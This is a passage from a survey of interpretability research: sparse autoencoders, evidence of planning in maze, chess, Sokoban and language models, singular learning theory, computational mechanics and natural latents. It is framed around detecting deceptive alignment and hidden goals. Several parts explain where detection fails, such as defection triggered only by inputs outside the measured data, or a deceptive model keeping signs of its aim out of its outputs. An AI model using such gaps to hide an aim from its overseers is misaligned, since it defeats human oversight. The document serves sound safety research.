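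The two sides are hard to tell apart in this case, because the same people at Anthropic held both the scientific and the safety aims. Theory-first research contributed a worry about deception and the demand for a guarantee that covers every case. Experimenters built the method, drawing on neuroscience and signal processing. They gave other experimenters trained SAEs, datasets and a long list of faults to fix. Theorists got a promise that a list of features could rule out deception, but no one could make that claim for any model.

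Several theory-first terms crossed over but changed meaning. A "treacherous turn" became a subject that a latent responds to. Bricken and colleagues found a chain of latents that had memorised a stock phrase from software licences, and suggested that this might be an instance of mechanistic anomaly detection. ARC uses that term for noticing when a model reaches a familiar output by an unfamiliar route, such as by tampering with the camera that guards the diamond. The licence phrase is at most a harmless analogue. "Feature" remained the least settled term, mostly because experimenters disagreed among themselves about what it meant.

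There is better evidence here than in the earlier cases that people changed their minds. DeepMind's team had made SAEs a top priority and then publicly deprioritized them. Sharkey helped develop SAEs and came to think the field had chosen the wrong fundamental unit. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, Kantamneni and colleagues recall being "initially tricked by promising results" that disappeared whenever they found a stronger baseline, although they had "really wanted SAEs to win". All of them were experimenters responding to experiments or to faults in their own methods. People who had doubted SAEs from the start had less to revise. When an outsider asked on a forum how much the bad news should change anyone's view, one commenter replied that it shouldn't matter much to anyone who already shared the commenter's view of SAEs.

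## The search for planning and goals inside networks

Even a complete dictionary of what a network represents would not show how the network uses those representations. The 2019 argument for deceptive alignment concerns the goal-directed search inside a mesa-optimiser (a learned optimiser). Between 2023 and 2025, experimenters looked for parts of that search procedure in a maze-solving agent, a chess engine, a commercial language model and networks that play a box-pushing game.

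The idea of a learned optimiser combines three claims about a network. It may represent future steps in a way that influences what it does now. It may search by comparing several courses of action. And it may have a goal of its own that stays the same across situations and determines which course of action it takes. A system can have some of these properties without the others. For example, a chess player who sees one checkmate and plays for it has looked ahead without searching. A route planner may search thousands of roads, but it has no goal of its own because its user supplies the destination.

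### Wentworth's proposal to redirect the search

Hubinger and colleagues had treated a learned optimiser mainly as a danger. John Wentworth, who works mostly on theory, suggested making use of one in *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* (2022). He assumed that a capable AI would develop an internal concept of something worth aiming at, such as what its user intends, and a search process general enough to work for many targets. Researchers would find both and rewire the network so that the search targets the concept. His slogan was "Just Retarget the Search".

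If this worked, researchers would set the objective directly and wouldn't have to worry about which one training had produced. They would still have to choose a good target, and Wentworth didn't think the method was robust enough to try on a superintelligence. If the system turned out not to contain the search, he thought it might not be very dangerous.

Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher at Google DeepMind, doubted in the comments on the proposal that the systems people care about would work this way. A model that can do 10¹⁵ calculations can't evaluate 10¹⁰⁰ plans. It might evaluate ten, or a million, but then most of the narrowing-down happens in whatever process suggests those plans, and redirecting the final choice might not help much. He preferred schemes that benefit even from weak interpretability tools, whereas retargeting needs very good ones.

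Shah and Wentworth argued about A* search, a standard method for finding routes. A* ranks a partial route by the steps taken so far plus an estimate of the distance left. Suppose a square is four steps from the start of a maze, and the exit is three squares to the right and four up. If we ignore the walls, the straight-line distance left is √(3² + 4²) = 5, so the square scores 9. Shah thought powerful systems would need estimates specialised for one goal, so researchers who changed the goal would have to replace the estimates too. Wentworth answered that ignoring some constraints automatically produces usable estimates, and that these often depend on the environment rather than the goal, just as the straight-line formula works for any exit.

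Another commenter offered chess as a counterexample. The chess program Stockfish is fast because it has specialised ways to tell whether a move is likely to win. These would be useless for collecting as many pawns as possible.

Shah and Wentworth eventually realised they had been imagining different kinds of network. Shah had pictured a network that is one big search for ways to achieve a single built-in objective. Wentworth had pictured a network that repeatedly calls a search routine for different subproblems, and he wanted to fix only the outermost call. Shah didn't consider the second kind a learned optimiser at all, because he couldn't see what its objective would be. He accepted that a network could work this way, but still expected real ones to be more closely adapted to their training tasks.

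### Moving the cheese in a maze-solver's activations

In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023), Mini, Grietzer and colleagues looked for goals in a network that steers a mouse through mazes. The network has 3.5 million parameters and processes an image of the whole maze through 15 convolutional layers. Other researchers, including Krueger and Sharkey, had trained it with a reward for reaching cheese that was always in the top right 5 × 5 squares. When the cheese is elsewhere, the mouse sometimes goes to it and sometimes heads for the top right anyway, much like the agent that learned to seek red things instead of doors.

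The team studied about 5,000 mazes in which the mouse must choose between a path to the cheese and a path to the corner. Always guessing "cheese" is right 71.4% of the time. A statistical model that uses three distances, such as how far the cheese is from the corner, is right 82.4% of the time. Straight-line distance to the cheese helped predict the mouse's choice even after the team accounted for walking distance, which would be strange if the mouse simply valued cheese less the further it had to walk.

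A layer halfway through the network has 128 channels, each a 16 × 16 grid of activations. The team found eleven channels with high values at the location of the cheese, and tested them by replacing their activations with ones from another maze. The mouse's most likely move at the fork changed in 40% of cases when the other maze had the cheese in a different place, and in 11% when the cheese was in the same place. So the channels mostly carry the cheese's location, along with some other information.

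Then the team changed a single activation out of 32,768, setting it to +5.5 in channel 55. The mouse often went to the corresponding part of the maze and ignored the real cheese, but the control was far from complete. They measured it by the geometric mean of the probabilities of the moves along the direct path to a target. With the single edit, this averaged 0.647 in 13 × 13 mazes, and editing all eleven channels raised it to 0.695. At a steady 0.647 per move, the mouse would follow a ten-step path without a detour about 1.3% of the time, and at 0.695 about 2.6%, though it could also arrive less directly. Placing real cheese at the target worked better than either edit, which suggests that the network also tracks cheese in other ways.

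The team's forum post describes the edit as "Locally retargeting the search", a phrase that clearly echoes Wentworth. But nobody had shown that the network searches. It is also unclear whether the edit changed a goal, because a high value in channel 55 could mark where the cheese is. If so, the edit gave the network a false location for the cheese and left its goal unchanged.

Another of the team's experiments supports this more modest reading. *Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network* describes a "cheese vector", computed by subtracting the network's activations for a maze without cheese from its activations for the same maze with cheese. Subtracting this vector from later activations usually made the mouse ignore the cheese, but adding it did almost nothing. Subtraction also worked in other mazes if the cheese was in about the same place. One team member suggested that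 subtraction hid the cheese from the network, and that addition had no effect because the network was already detecting it. This explanation is incomplete, because the mouse sometimes behaved differently from a mouse in a maze with no cheese.

### A knight sacrifice in Leela

Chess allows a cleaner test of planning because a strong chess engine can usually identify the best future moves. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) examines a network from the engine Leela Chess Zero. The full engine explicitly searches through moves, but the researchers switched off the search and studied the network alone. The network has 109 million parameters and chooses each move in a single pass, yet it has a rating of over 2600 on the website Lichess.

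In one puzzle, white wins by moving a knight to g6. Black's only reply is to take the knight with a pawn, which opens a line to the black king, and white's rook moves to h4 for checkmate. Without the rook move to follow it, the knight move would lose a knight for nothing. The researchers wanted to know whether Leela chooses the knight move because of the later rook move.

They used activation patching. They copied the position with one small change, on h6, and recorded Leela's activations on the copy. Then they ran Leela on the original position and replaced the activation for one square in one layer with the one from the copy. They had selected changes that strongly affected Leela's preferred move but barely affected a weaker network's, hoping to avoid differences that simple rules of thumb would pick up.

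In the early layers, replacing the activation on h6 had the largest effect, as expected, because the two positions differed only there. In the late layers, the most important square was g6, where the knight lands. In the middle layers, it was h4. The knight doesn't go to h4, and no rook is there yet, but replacing the activation there made Leela less likely to move the knight to g6.

The pattern held on average across the puzzles. In layer 10, patching the square of the future move reduced the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88. Log odds are the natural logarithm of *p*/(1 − *p*), where *p* is the move's probability, so this reduction would lower a probability of 50% to about 13%. Jenner and colleagues also measured the largest effect of patching any other square in each puzzle, excluding the changed square and the first move's destination. These effects averaged only 0.55, which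 would lower 50% to about 37%.

Leela scores a move using only the final activations on the squares where the piece starts and lands. Information stored on h4 can therefore affect the knight move's score only if the network first moves it to one of those squares. Jenner and colleagues found an attention head in layer 12 that often does this. The head has 4,096 attention weights, one for each ordered pair of squares. The researchers set to zero only the weight that carries information from the future move's square to the first move's square. In more than 10% of puzzles, this cut the log odds of the correct move by more than 1.5, enough to lower a probability of 50% to 18%. Setting the other 4,095 weights to zero together had a much smaller effect.

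Leela also has heads that attend along the legal moves of a particular piece, including 29 for rooks. In the knight puzzle, the researchers would stop the rook heads from carrying information out of h4, except back to the rook's starting square, so Leela could still consider the rook's move but not its consequences. On puzzles with longer solutions, this intervention reduced the log odds of the correct move by at least 1.5 in 60% of cases. Doing the same to the heads for other pieces had little effect.

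The team also trained a probe, which predicted the future move with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for the same kind of probe on a network with random weights. The probe alone would have shown only a correlation, but the interventions show that Leela uses the information. General damage to the network probably doesn't explain the interventions' effects, because equally large changes elsewhere did very little.

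However, Jenner and colleagues chose their puzzles to favour look-ahead. They started with 900,000 and kept 22,500 that Leela could solve and a weaker network couldn't. Some of these still showed no effect.

### Pattern recognition, look-ahead and search

A reader of Jenner's forum post, also called *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, thought that Leela might not be looking ahead even in these puzzles. Over many games, a network could learn that the knight sacrifice works when the king is in the corner and a rook can reach the right file. It could also learn exceptions, such as a black knight that guards h4 or a bishop that can drop back to h6. Such a network would also need information about h4, so removing that information would do the same damage. It would fail only on combinations that weren't in its training data, where a network that works through the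 moves would still account for the bishop.

Jenner saw a spectrum rather than two categories. A network could memorise the pattern for particular squares, or learn it for all rooks on the edge of the board, or for any piece that can block any checkmate. He placed Leela somewhere in the middle, because the same attention heads seem to consider future moves in a wide range of positions. The reader proposed an experiment to separate the two explanations. Researchers would train a network to predict both the best move and whether there is a forced checkmate, but leave one type of checkmate out of the examples for the second task. A network that looks ahead could follow its own predicted moves to the end and find the checkmate anyway. A separate reply, *Evidence against Learned Search in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024), argued for the sceptical view.

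Neither explanation settles whether Leela compares several lines of play, which is why the paper's title refers to look-ahead and not search. In the podcast interview *Erik Jenner on Learned Look-Ahead* (Filan, 2024), Jenner described an informal test on a few positions with two ways to start a winning sequence. Leela still evaluated the position as winning when the researchers interfered with one of the starting moves, but not when they interfered with both. One would expect this if Leela checks whether either move works, but the team never turned the test into a systematic experiment.

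Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, has since reported evidence that Leela considers several sequences of moves and processes information about positions up to seven moves ahead, though how far it looks ahead varies greatly with the position. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) repeats Jenner's tests on puzzles that the network "forgets", and attributes the failures to learned preferences that override the look-ahead.

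### Sokoban networks that revise their plans

The best evidence for search comes from Sokoban, a game in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. The player can't pull a box, so one careless push can make a level impossible to finish. In 2019, researchers at DeepMind introduced a recurrent network for this game, which carries activations over from each step to the next. The network solved more levels when it had extra time to compute before its first move, as one would expect of a planner.

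Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, trained linear probes on such a network to predict, for each square, how the agent would next step onto that square and in which direction it would next push a box off it. Together, these predictions map the agent's plan. When the researchers changed the network's activations by adding the probes' directions for a different route, the agent often took that route.

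*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) explains part of how the plan forms. Some channels in the network each represent a direction of movement, and a high value on a square means the agent will push a box from that square in that direction. The weights extend these values from square to square, forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, until the paths meet. If a path runs into an obstacle, negative values spread back along it and erase its last few steps, so another route can take over.

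This is a kind of search, since the network starts routes, abandons bad ones and tries others. The analysis is also more mechanistic than any existing account of Leela, because it describes how the weights construct the plan. But the game displays the targets on the board, so the network could plan toward them without having any further objective. These experiments don't show what it would pursue if the targets meant something else.

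### A rhyme chosen before the line begins

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic report that Claude 3.5 Haiku planned the rhyme in advance when writing a rhyming couplet. They had expected it to improvise until the end of the second line and only then look for a word that rhymes, since a model that writes one word at a time could produce a couplet that way.

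They used attribution graphs, which are diagrams of how a model's internal features contribute to its output on one prompt. They first trained a substitute for the layers that process each position in the text separately. The substitute resembles a sparse autoencoder, but it predicts those layers' output instead of reconstructing its own input. They then ran the prompt through the model with the substitute in place, kept the attention patterns from the original model, and calculated how much each of the substitute's active latents added to each later one. If a latent has a strength of 2 and its connection to another has a weight of 0.3, it adds 0.6. They included error terms for whatever the substitute got wrong, then removed the connections that contributed little.

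An attribution graph doesn't explain why the attention heads moved information where they did. It also describes the substitute model, which may not work the way the original does. The researchers therefore treat the graph as a source of hypotheses, which they test by changing activations in the original model.

For the first line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", Haiku wrote a second line ending in "rabbit". Latents for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before Haiku began the second line. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit" at that point, the model wrote a line ending in "habit". When they suppressed it and added "green", the line ended in "green", and the words before it changed to lead up to the new ending. If the latents had only been reacting to the sound of "grab it", adding "green" shouldn't have changed the whole line.

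### Evidence for each of the three claims

| Network | Represents future steps | Compares alternatives | Has a stable goal of its own |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maze agent | No test | No test | Several goals, which vary with the maze |
| Leela | Yes, in selected puzzles | Some evidence | No test |
| Sokoban networks | Yes | Yes, at least by abandoning blocked routes | No test; the game supplies the targets |
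| Claude 3.5 Haiku | Yes, for rhymes | Two candidate words, but no sign of how it chose | No test; the prompt supplies the task |

Interventions on three very different kinds of network support the claim that networks represent future steps and use them. Only the Sokoban experiments give good support for the claim that networks search. None of the experiments found a stable internal goal, and only the maze team set out to study goals.

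The maze results fit shard theory better. According to this theory, training gives an agent several goals, and different situations activate different ones. Alexander Turner, who works on the theory, supervised the project. Before it began, he had proposed checking whether straight-line distance to the cheese affects the mouse's choice, and the team had predicted that it would. An agent with several goals is harder to retarget, because redirecting one goal leaves the others in place. The edited mouse sometimes ignored its new target, as the original mouse sometimes ignored the cheese.

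Jenner considered his results scientifically interesting but "only mildly useful for AI safety". The usual safety reasons for studying learned search depend on a network representing its objective compactly, in what he called a "goal slot", and he thought it quite unlikely that Leela has one. It could search for good moves without representing the aim of winning anywhere. He also didn't think his experiments would have revealed it if Leela were pursuing some other objective that usually goes along with winning.

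A more hopeful commenter suggested that if researchers could read the future actions that justify a model's present action, they might notice that it was planning a coup, even if it didn't represent its objective explicitly. Jenner agreed that explicit objectives might matter less than his post had suggested, but he doubted that the method would transfer easily from chess. In chess, researchers know what the pieces and moves are, and they can use stronger engines to find the right reason for a move. With a model that acts in the world, they might not have a single example in which they know for certain why it did something.

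### What theorists and experimenters exchanged over search

Theory-first researchers contributed the idea of a learned optimiser and a proposal for what to do with one. Experimenters contributed patching, probes, and games simple enough for them to recognise a plan. Their work also gave examples of planning to theorists who had argued about whether trained networks would search, and Jenner and colleagues suggested using networks like Leela to study the risks described in the 2019 paper. However, nobody had found a search with a replaceable target, which Wentworth's proposal requires.

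Researchers adapted the meaning of shared terms to suit their experiments. Jenner told Filan that his team would ideally have found a clear search tree, but settled on a broader definition of look-ahead that they could demonstrate. The meaning of "retargeting" changed more. Wentworth used it to mean giving a general-purpose search a new objective, while the maze team used it to mean changing a number to steer the mouse. Theorists also disagreed with each other, as Shah and Wentworth found when they tried to say what counts as a learned optimiser.

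Several researchers changed their minds, mostly about what networks can do. Lindsey and colleagues had expected to find improvisation but found planning. Jenner had assumed that finding evidence of search would go along with understanding the network, but he found it surprisingly easy to detect look-ahead while understanding very little else. At the start of the maze project, Turner gave a 60% chance that simple edits to activations could quickly remove or modify a language model's values. He lowered this to 35% when other edits failed on the mouse, then raised it to 65% five days later after seeing further results and related work.

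## Mathematical theorists who moved into interpretability

The experimenters who looked for search in chess and Sokoban networks were testing an idea from theory. Other researchers brought their own mathematical theories to interpretability and tested them on trained networks, much as ARC did with its tiny networks. Three such theories are singular learning theory, computational mechanics and the theory of natural abstractions. Before anyone looks inside a particular network, each theory predicts something about what a learner should contain, but researchers have tested some of these predictions much more extensively than others.

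### The free energy of a solution

The Japanese mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed singular learning theory (SLT), a branch of statistics for models, such as neural networks, in which many parameter settings produce the same behaviour. Timaeus, an AI safety research organisation launched in October 2023, applies SLT to alignment through developmental interpretability, the study of how structure forms inside a network during training.

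The theory's central quantity is the local learning coefficient, written λ, which measures how tightly the data constrain a solution. Suppose a network has a single weight *w*, and its loss (its error on the data) is lowest at *w* = 0. If the loss rises as *w*², the weights with a loss below some small ε lie between −√ε and √ε, a range of length 2ε^(1/2). If the loss rises as *w*⁴, the range has length 2ε^(1/4). The coefficient λ is the exponent of ε, so it is 1/2 in the first case and 1/4 in the second. With ε = 0.0001, the ranges have lengths 0.02 and 0.2, so the second is ten times as wide. A weight that doesn't affect the loss adds nothing to λ.

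Two losses can differ in steepness and have the same λ. A loss of 100*w*² rises much faster than *w*², but for both, the range of *w* that keeps the loss below ε shrinks in proportion to ε^(1/2), so λ is 1/2. When several weights affect the loss independently, their contributions to λ add up, and λ works as a count of the parameters the solution actually uses.

The coefficient matters because of Watanabe's free-energy formula. Leaving out smaller terms, the free energy of a region around a solution is

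*F* ≈ *nL* + λ log *n*

where *n* is the number of training examples and *L* is the average loss at the solution. A Bayesian learner, which spreads its confidence over all parameter settings and updates on evidence, puts most of its confidence in the region with the lowest *F*. Suppose a crude solution has a loss of 0.6 and λ = 5, and a refined one has a loss of 0.5 and λ = 25. After 1,000 examples, their free energies are about 635 and 673, so the learner favours the crude solution. After 2,000, they are about 1,238 and 1,190, and it favours the refined one. Learning should therefore proceed in jumps, from simple solutions to more accurate and more complicated ones.

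The formula also bears on the 2019 argument for deceptive alignment. A deceptive model and a sincere one could have the same training loss, and the formula would then favour the one with the smaller λ. Hubinger and colleagues had argued informally about which would be simpler, and λ gives "simpler" a precise meaning. But ordinary training is not Bayesian inference, and researchers would need a deceptive network before they could compare the two values.

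### Stages in the training of small transformers

Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, tested whether λ marks real changes in a network as it learns. Transformers are the kind of network behind current language models. The team saved copies of two small ones throughout training and estimated λ for each copy. To do this, they let the weights wander in small random steps, with one pull toward lower loss and another back to the starting point, and then computed

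λ estimate = *n*β × (average loss while wandering − loss at the start)

where β controls how strongly the loss restrains the weights. Without the pull back to the start, the average rise in loss is 1/(2*n*β) for *w*² and 1/(4*n*β) for *w*⁴, which gives 1/2 and 1/4 as it should.

Their language model had two layers and about 3 million parameters. The researchers plotted the estimates over time, put a boundary wherever the curve levelled off, and checked what the model had learned between boundaries. Up to step 900, it learned which token tends to follow which. By step 6,500, it had begun to use the positions of tokens and could predict common sequences of three or four tokens. From step 6,500 to step 17,000, it built an induction circuit, which completes repeated sequences. Heads that attend to the previous token formed first, and the induction heads formed after step 8,500. The team found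 no significant change in a fifth stage. The first four stages appeared in all five training runs that started from different random weights.

The other network had about 50,000 parameters and learned to do linear regression on examples in its input. Standard measures of curvature revealed only one of its four stage boundaries. Late in training, its estimated λ fell sharply as many of the weights in its last layers went to zero, and the network became less reliable on unusually large inputs.

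The theory's standard examples are jumps to a higher λ, so it doesn't easily explain these falls, and Hoogland and colleagues call a full account of them an open problem. They also point out that λ is defined only at a minimum of the loss, and a network in mid-training usually isn't at one. The estimates were stable anyway, and nobody has yet explained why. The experiment also doesn't show that changes in λ cause anything. The method's practical appeal is that researchers can notice a change in a network before they know what to look for, although they still have to work out what changed.

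### Larger models and an outside test

At first, Timaeus was unsure whether anyone could estimate these quantities at a useful scale, or whether the theory's predictions held for realistic models. By the end of 2024, it reported scaling its main techniques to models with billions of parameters, "eliminating our main concerns around tractability". *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (2025) found that estimates of λ closely track how far researchers can compress models in the Pythia suite, a set of open language models.

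More recent work uses susceptibilities, which measure how a part of the network responds to a slight change in the mix of training data. *Towards Spectroscopy* (2026) grouped tokens by these responses and found 510 interpretable clusters in a Pythia model with 14 million parameters. Of these, 50.8% matched features from sparse autoencoders. The clusters remained coherent in models with up to 1.4 billion parameters. *Patterning* (2026) reverses the calculation to find changes in the training data that would produce a desired internal structure. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) applies this method to biases in reward models, which score a language model's answers during training.

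Ji, Wang and Sun (2026), in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, checked the theory against a circuit they had identified independently. The three computer scientists at the University of California, Los Angeles, chose the task of closing nested brackets in the right order because the correct algorithm is known exactly. They used only interventions to find a five-stage circuit for the task in Pythia-1B, then measured the geometry around each of the model's 144 components at all 154 published checkpoints.

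When a component's role in the task changed, the curvature around its weights tended to change too, with a median correlation of 0.51. Much of this correlation came from a trend shared by the whole model. The result is also mixed for SLT, because curvature differs between 100*w*² and *w*², while λ is by design the same for both. A count of constrained directions, which is closer to λ, tracked changes across the components as a group but not the growth of a component already in the circuit.

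Ji and colleagues also criticise the standard way of estimating λ in large models. With the usual settings, the method moves each weight by several times the weight's own size and alters the model's predictions, so the estimate no longer describes the neighbourhood of the trained model. If the pull towards the trained weights is made strong enough to prevent this, the estimate reflects little except that pull. Ji and colleagues note that, by 2026, other researchers had applied SLT methods to a Pythia model with 6.9 billion parameters and a reward model with 9 billion. Given the problems with estimating λ, applying a method to models of this size is not enough to show that it measures the right thing in them.

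### Catching a hidden aim as it forms

Shallow Review's *Learning dynamics and developmental interpretability* describes the safety plan behind this work, which is to find when new structures form, predict dangerous capabilities, and intervene before deceptiveness develops. Olah proposed audits during development for a similar purpose.

λ depends on the average loss over a dataset, so it can miss rare inputs, as Goh's standard of unchanged accuracy can. Weights that make a network defect only on inputs outside the dataset contribute nothing to λ. Researchers can measure λ on other data, but they have to know which data would reveal the problem. Hoogland and colleagues also expect only large-scale changes to produce clear stages, and a hidden aim may not involve such a change.

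In his talk *Singular Learning Theory and AI Safety* (2025), Jesse Hoogland of Timaeus argues for continuing this work by comparing AI to the steam engine, which people built before they had the science to prevent disasters. He wants a theory of how data shape a model's internal structure, because it would help people choose safer training data as well as inspect finished models. That makes *Patterning* more relevant to safety than another count of stages would be. But his argument supports having some theory of learning, and engineers could find one other than singular learning theory more useful.

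### Belief states over a hidden process

Physicists developed computational mechanics to study the limits of prediction in chaotic systems. Adam Shai, the former neuroscientist who disputed Sharkey's account of paradigms, founded the research group Simplex with Paul Riechers to apply it to neural networks. They start from the observation that a language model learns to predict text without access to the process that produced it.

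Consider a source that repeats the pattern 0, 1, random digit. It has three hidden states: about to write the 0, about to write the 1, and about to write a random digit. An observer who starts partway through gives each state a probability of 1/3. If the first digit is a 1, the source was either at the "1" step, which always produces a 1, or at the random step, which produces one half the time. So the observer now gives a probability of 2/3 to the random step coming next, and 1/3 to the "0" step. In general, if η is the list of probabilities and *x* is the next token, the new list is

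η′ = η*T*⁽ˣ⁾ / (η*T*⁽ˣ⁾**1**)

Each entry of the table *T*⁽ˣ⁾ is the probability that the source emits *x* while moving from one hidden state to another. The denominator makes the new probabilities add up to one. Researchers call each list of these probabilities a belief state.

With three hidden states, every belief state is a point in a triangle, and each corner represents certainty that the source is in one of the states. For a source called Mess3, which produces the letters A, B and C, the possible points form a fractal, a pattern that repeats at smaller and smaller scales. This happens because each new letter maps the triangle into a smaller, distorted copy of itself. Simplex predicted that a transformer trained only to guess the next letter would contain this fractal in its activations.

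Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) tested this prediction in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*. They trained a transformer on Mess3 and recorded its activations in the final layer, which are 64 numbers at each position. They also used the formula to calculate the correct belief state for every input. They then used linear regression, a method related to the linear probe, to look for a plane in the 64-dimensional space where the activations matched the belief states. In that plane, the activations formed the predicted fractal.

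Regression can find patterns by accident, so the team ran several controls. The fractal was absent at the start of training and emerged gradually. It still appeared when they fitted the regression on 20% of the data and tested it on the remaining 80%. When they kept the fractal but randomly reassigned its points to inputs, the regression put every point in the centre of the triangle.

A network might represent only its guess about the next token, so the team tried another source. It writes two random bits and then a third that is 1 only if the two differ. This source has 36 belief states, many of which give the same prediction for the next bit. Distances between activations matched distances between belief states with an *R*² of 0.95 (1 would be a perfect fit), compared with 0.31 for distances between next-bit predictions. The network had therefore kept information about bits further ahead.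 This information was spread across the layers, and no single layer contained the full geometry. The result was not inevitable, since someone had built a transformer by hand that does the task perfectly without representing the belief states linearly.

Shai and colleagues acknowledge that their data sources had only three to five hidden states and two or three tokens. They showed that the belief states are present in the network but not that it updates them in a Bayesian way, and a probe can find information that a network doesn't use. Ordinary language would have far more hidden states than the network has dimensions, so the network would have to compress them somehow.

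### From coins to Gemma

*Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025), from Simplex, shows part of how the fractal forms. A belief state changes one token at a time, but attention adds up contributions from all earlier tokens at once. Attention first builds a different fractal, and the next part of the network then produces the final one. Simplex derived the shape of the intermediate fractal by working out what an observer could believe under attention's restrictions, and the activations matched it well but not perfectly.

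Another 2025 project applied the theory to mixtures of sources. For example, somebody might pick one of 29 coins at random, with chances of heads from 1/30 to 29/30, and flip it repeatedly. If the first flip is heads, an observer who doesn't know which coin was picked should give the next flip a 66% chance of being heads. If the coin is in fact fair, this raises the observer's expected loss from 1 bit to about 1.07, and the loss falls again only after more flips. Simplex's trained networks showed the same temporary rise. The researchers suggest that language models use a similar process to infer which kind of text, or which persona, they are dealing with.

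In *The Geometry of Nonergodic Composition*, Ray, Riechers and Shai trained transformers on a mixture of two Mess3 sources. With two sources, the correct belief state also includes a probability for each source. A linear map recovered this belief state from the activations with an *R*² of about 0.985, compared with 0.45 in an untrained network.

All of this work used artificial data. *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (Levinson, 2026) looked for similar shapes in Gemma-2-9B, a 9-billion-parameter language model. Levinson, an independent researcher with funding from Simplex, used SAE features to find groups of activations that might form a triangle or its higher-dimensional equivalent. He checked the procedure on a network where he knew the answer, and identified 13 promising groups in Gemma. Nobody knows the true hidden states behind ordinary text, so it is hard to tell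 a real belief state from something that merely has the right shape. Levinson considers it an open question whether language models have this geometry.

Simplex's founders connect their work to deception. In an interview with Astera, the institute that funds them, they describe mismatches between an AI's behaviour and its internal processing as a reason to study activations. However, a belief state describes what a predictor should expect from its source and includes no aims. It might show that a model has inferred it is reading a test, which would be useful to an auditor, but not what the model intends to do about it. In the AXRP episode *Adam Shai and Paul Riechers on Computational Mechanics* (2024), Riechers said he wouldn't call the theory the answer to all of interpretability and AI safety. The group responds to doubts about scale by saying it is now working toward large language models.

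### Natural latents

John Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis, which is closer to philosophy, is that different minds learning about the same world will mostly arrive at the same high-level concepts, because there are only so many good ways to summarize it. If the hypothesis is true, an AI will probably have a concept of a tree that matches the human one, and perhaps a matching concept of what its user wants. Wentworth's plan to retarget a network's search depends on something like this being true.

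Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, turn part of the hypothesis into a theorem. They consider two agents who make the same predictions about what they observe but explain it with different hidden variables, or latents. The question is when one agent can be sure that its latent is a function of the other's, so that translation is possible. Let *X*₁ and *X*₂ be two parts of the observations and Λ a latent. In the two-part case, Λ is natural if it meets two conditions:

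- Mediation: *P*(*X*₁, *X*₂ | Λ) = *P*(*X*₁ | Λ) *P*(*X*₂ | Λ). Once someone knows Λ, neither part gives any further information about the other.
- Redundancy: *P*(Λ | *X*₁, *X*₂) = *P*(Λ | *X*₁) = *P*(Λ | *X*₂). Either part alone gives as much information about Λ as both together.

For example, let *X*₁ and *X*₂ each be 1,000 flips of the same bent coin, and let Λ be its chance of landing heads. Given Λ, the two sets of flips are independent. Either set can be used to estimate Λ to within about 0.016, the typical sampling error for a coin that is nearly fair. Redundancy therefore holds only approximately, so it matters that Wentworth and Lorell's theorems allow for small errors.

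The reason translation works is easiest to see when each part determines Λ exactly. Suppose the other agent has a latent Λ′ that also satisfies mediation. Given Λ′, the two parts are independent, so the value of Λ computed from *X*₁ is independent of the value computed from *X*₂. Since these two values are always equal, they can be independent only if they don't vary once Λ′ is given, so Λ′ determines Λ. Wentworth and Lorell also show that, without further assumptions, no weaker conditions would guarantee this.

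The theorem is about ideal Bayesian agents, so it has no model size, unlike the SLT and Simplex experiments. To apply it to a network, researchers would have to choose the parts, find a candidate latent in the activations and check both conditions. The closest experimental evidence is the work on universality by Olah's team and by SAE researchers. Those results fit the hypothesis, but similar networks trained on similar data might share features for other reasons, and the researchers did not test mediation or redundancy.

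Christiano's diamond example shows how far the theorem is from solving ELK. The theorem gives conditions under which a translation between two sets of concepts must exist, whereas ARC needed a training method that would find the translation and favor it over a simulation of the human. Those conditions also may not hold in the vault. Once a thief has tampered with the camera, the footage no longer reveals whether the diamond is there, so the redundancy condition fails. The condition is even less likely to hold for a deceptive model's aim if the observations are the model's outputs, because the model keeps most of them free of any sign of the aim. Researchers could use activations as the observations instead, but they would then have to show that the aim leaves traces in several separate parts of the network.

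### Whether other researchers use the mathematics

SLT is the theory best known to outsiders. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety*, a 2024 review, calls developmental interpretability "primarily a distinct field" that often intersects with mechanistic interpretability. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a 2026 survey, treats λ as a successful signature of a model's effective complexity. Ji and colleagues used the theory in an experiment of their own. Still, *Shallow Review* estimates that only 10 to 50 full-time researchers work on learning dynamics and developmental interpretability.

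Computational mechanics has spread mostly through people whom Simplex trained or funded. The group has mentored fellows in two research programmes and helped run a hackathon, where one participant found belief states in recurrent networks. The mathematical groups also share people. For example, one researcher on the 2024 fractal paper was affiliated with Timaeus.

The theorists brought definitions and predictions, and practitioners supplied most of what was needed to test them, including induction heads, probes, SAEs and the Pythia checkpoints. Hoogland and colleagues could tell that their stages were meaningful largely because Anthropic researchers had already described the induction circuit. The surveys suggest that practitioners have so far received less from the theorists. They have gained a measure of complexity and some toy networks with known answers, but an SAE researcher can work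 without either.

The two groups use several of the same words for different ideas. A practitioner may use "phase transition" to mean a sudden drop in a loss curve, while in SLT it means a shift of Bayesian confidence from one region of parameters to another. A commenter on the post announcing Timaeus asked people to specify which they meant. "Belief" also has two meanings. For Burns and colleagues it was what a model represents as true, while Simplex uses it for a probability distribution over the states of the process that generated the text. Shai and colleagues didn't expect these belief states to correspond one-to-one with features.

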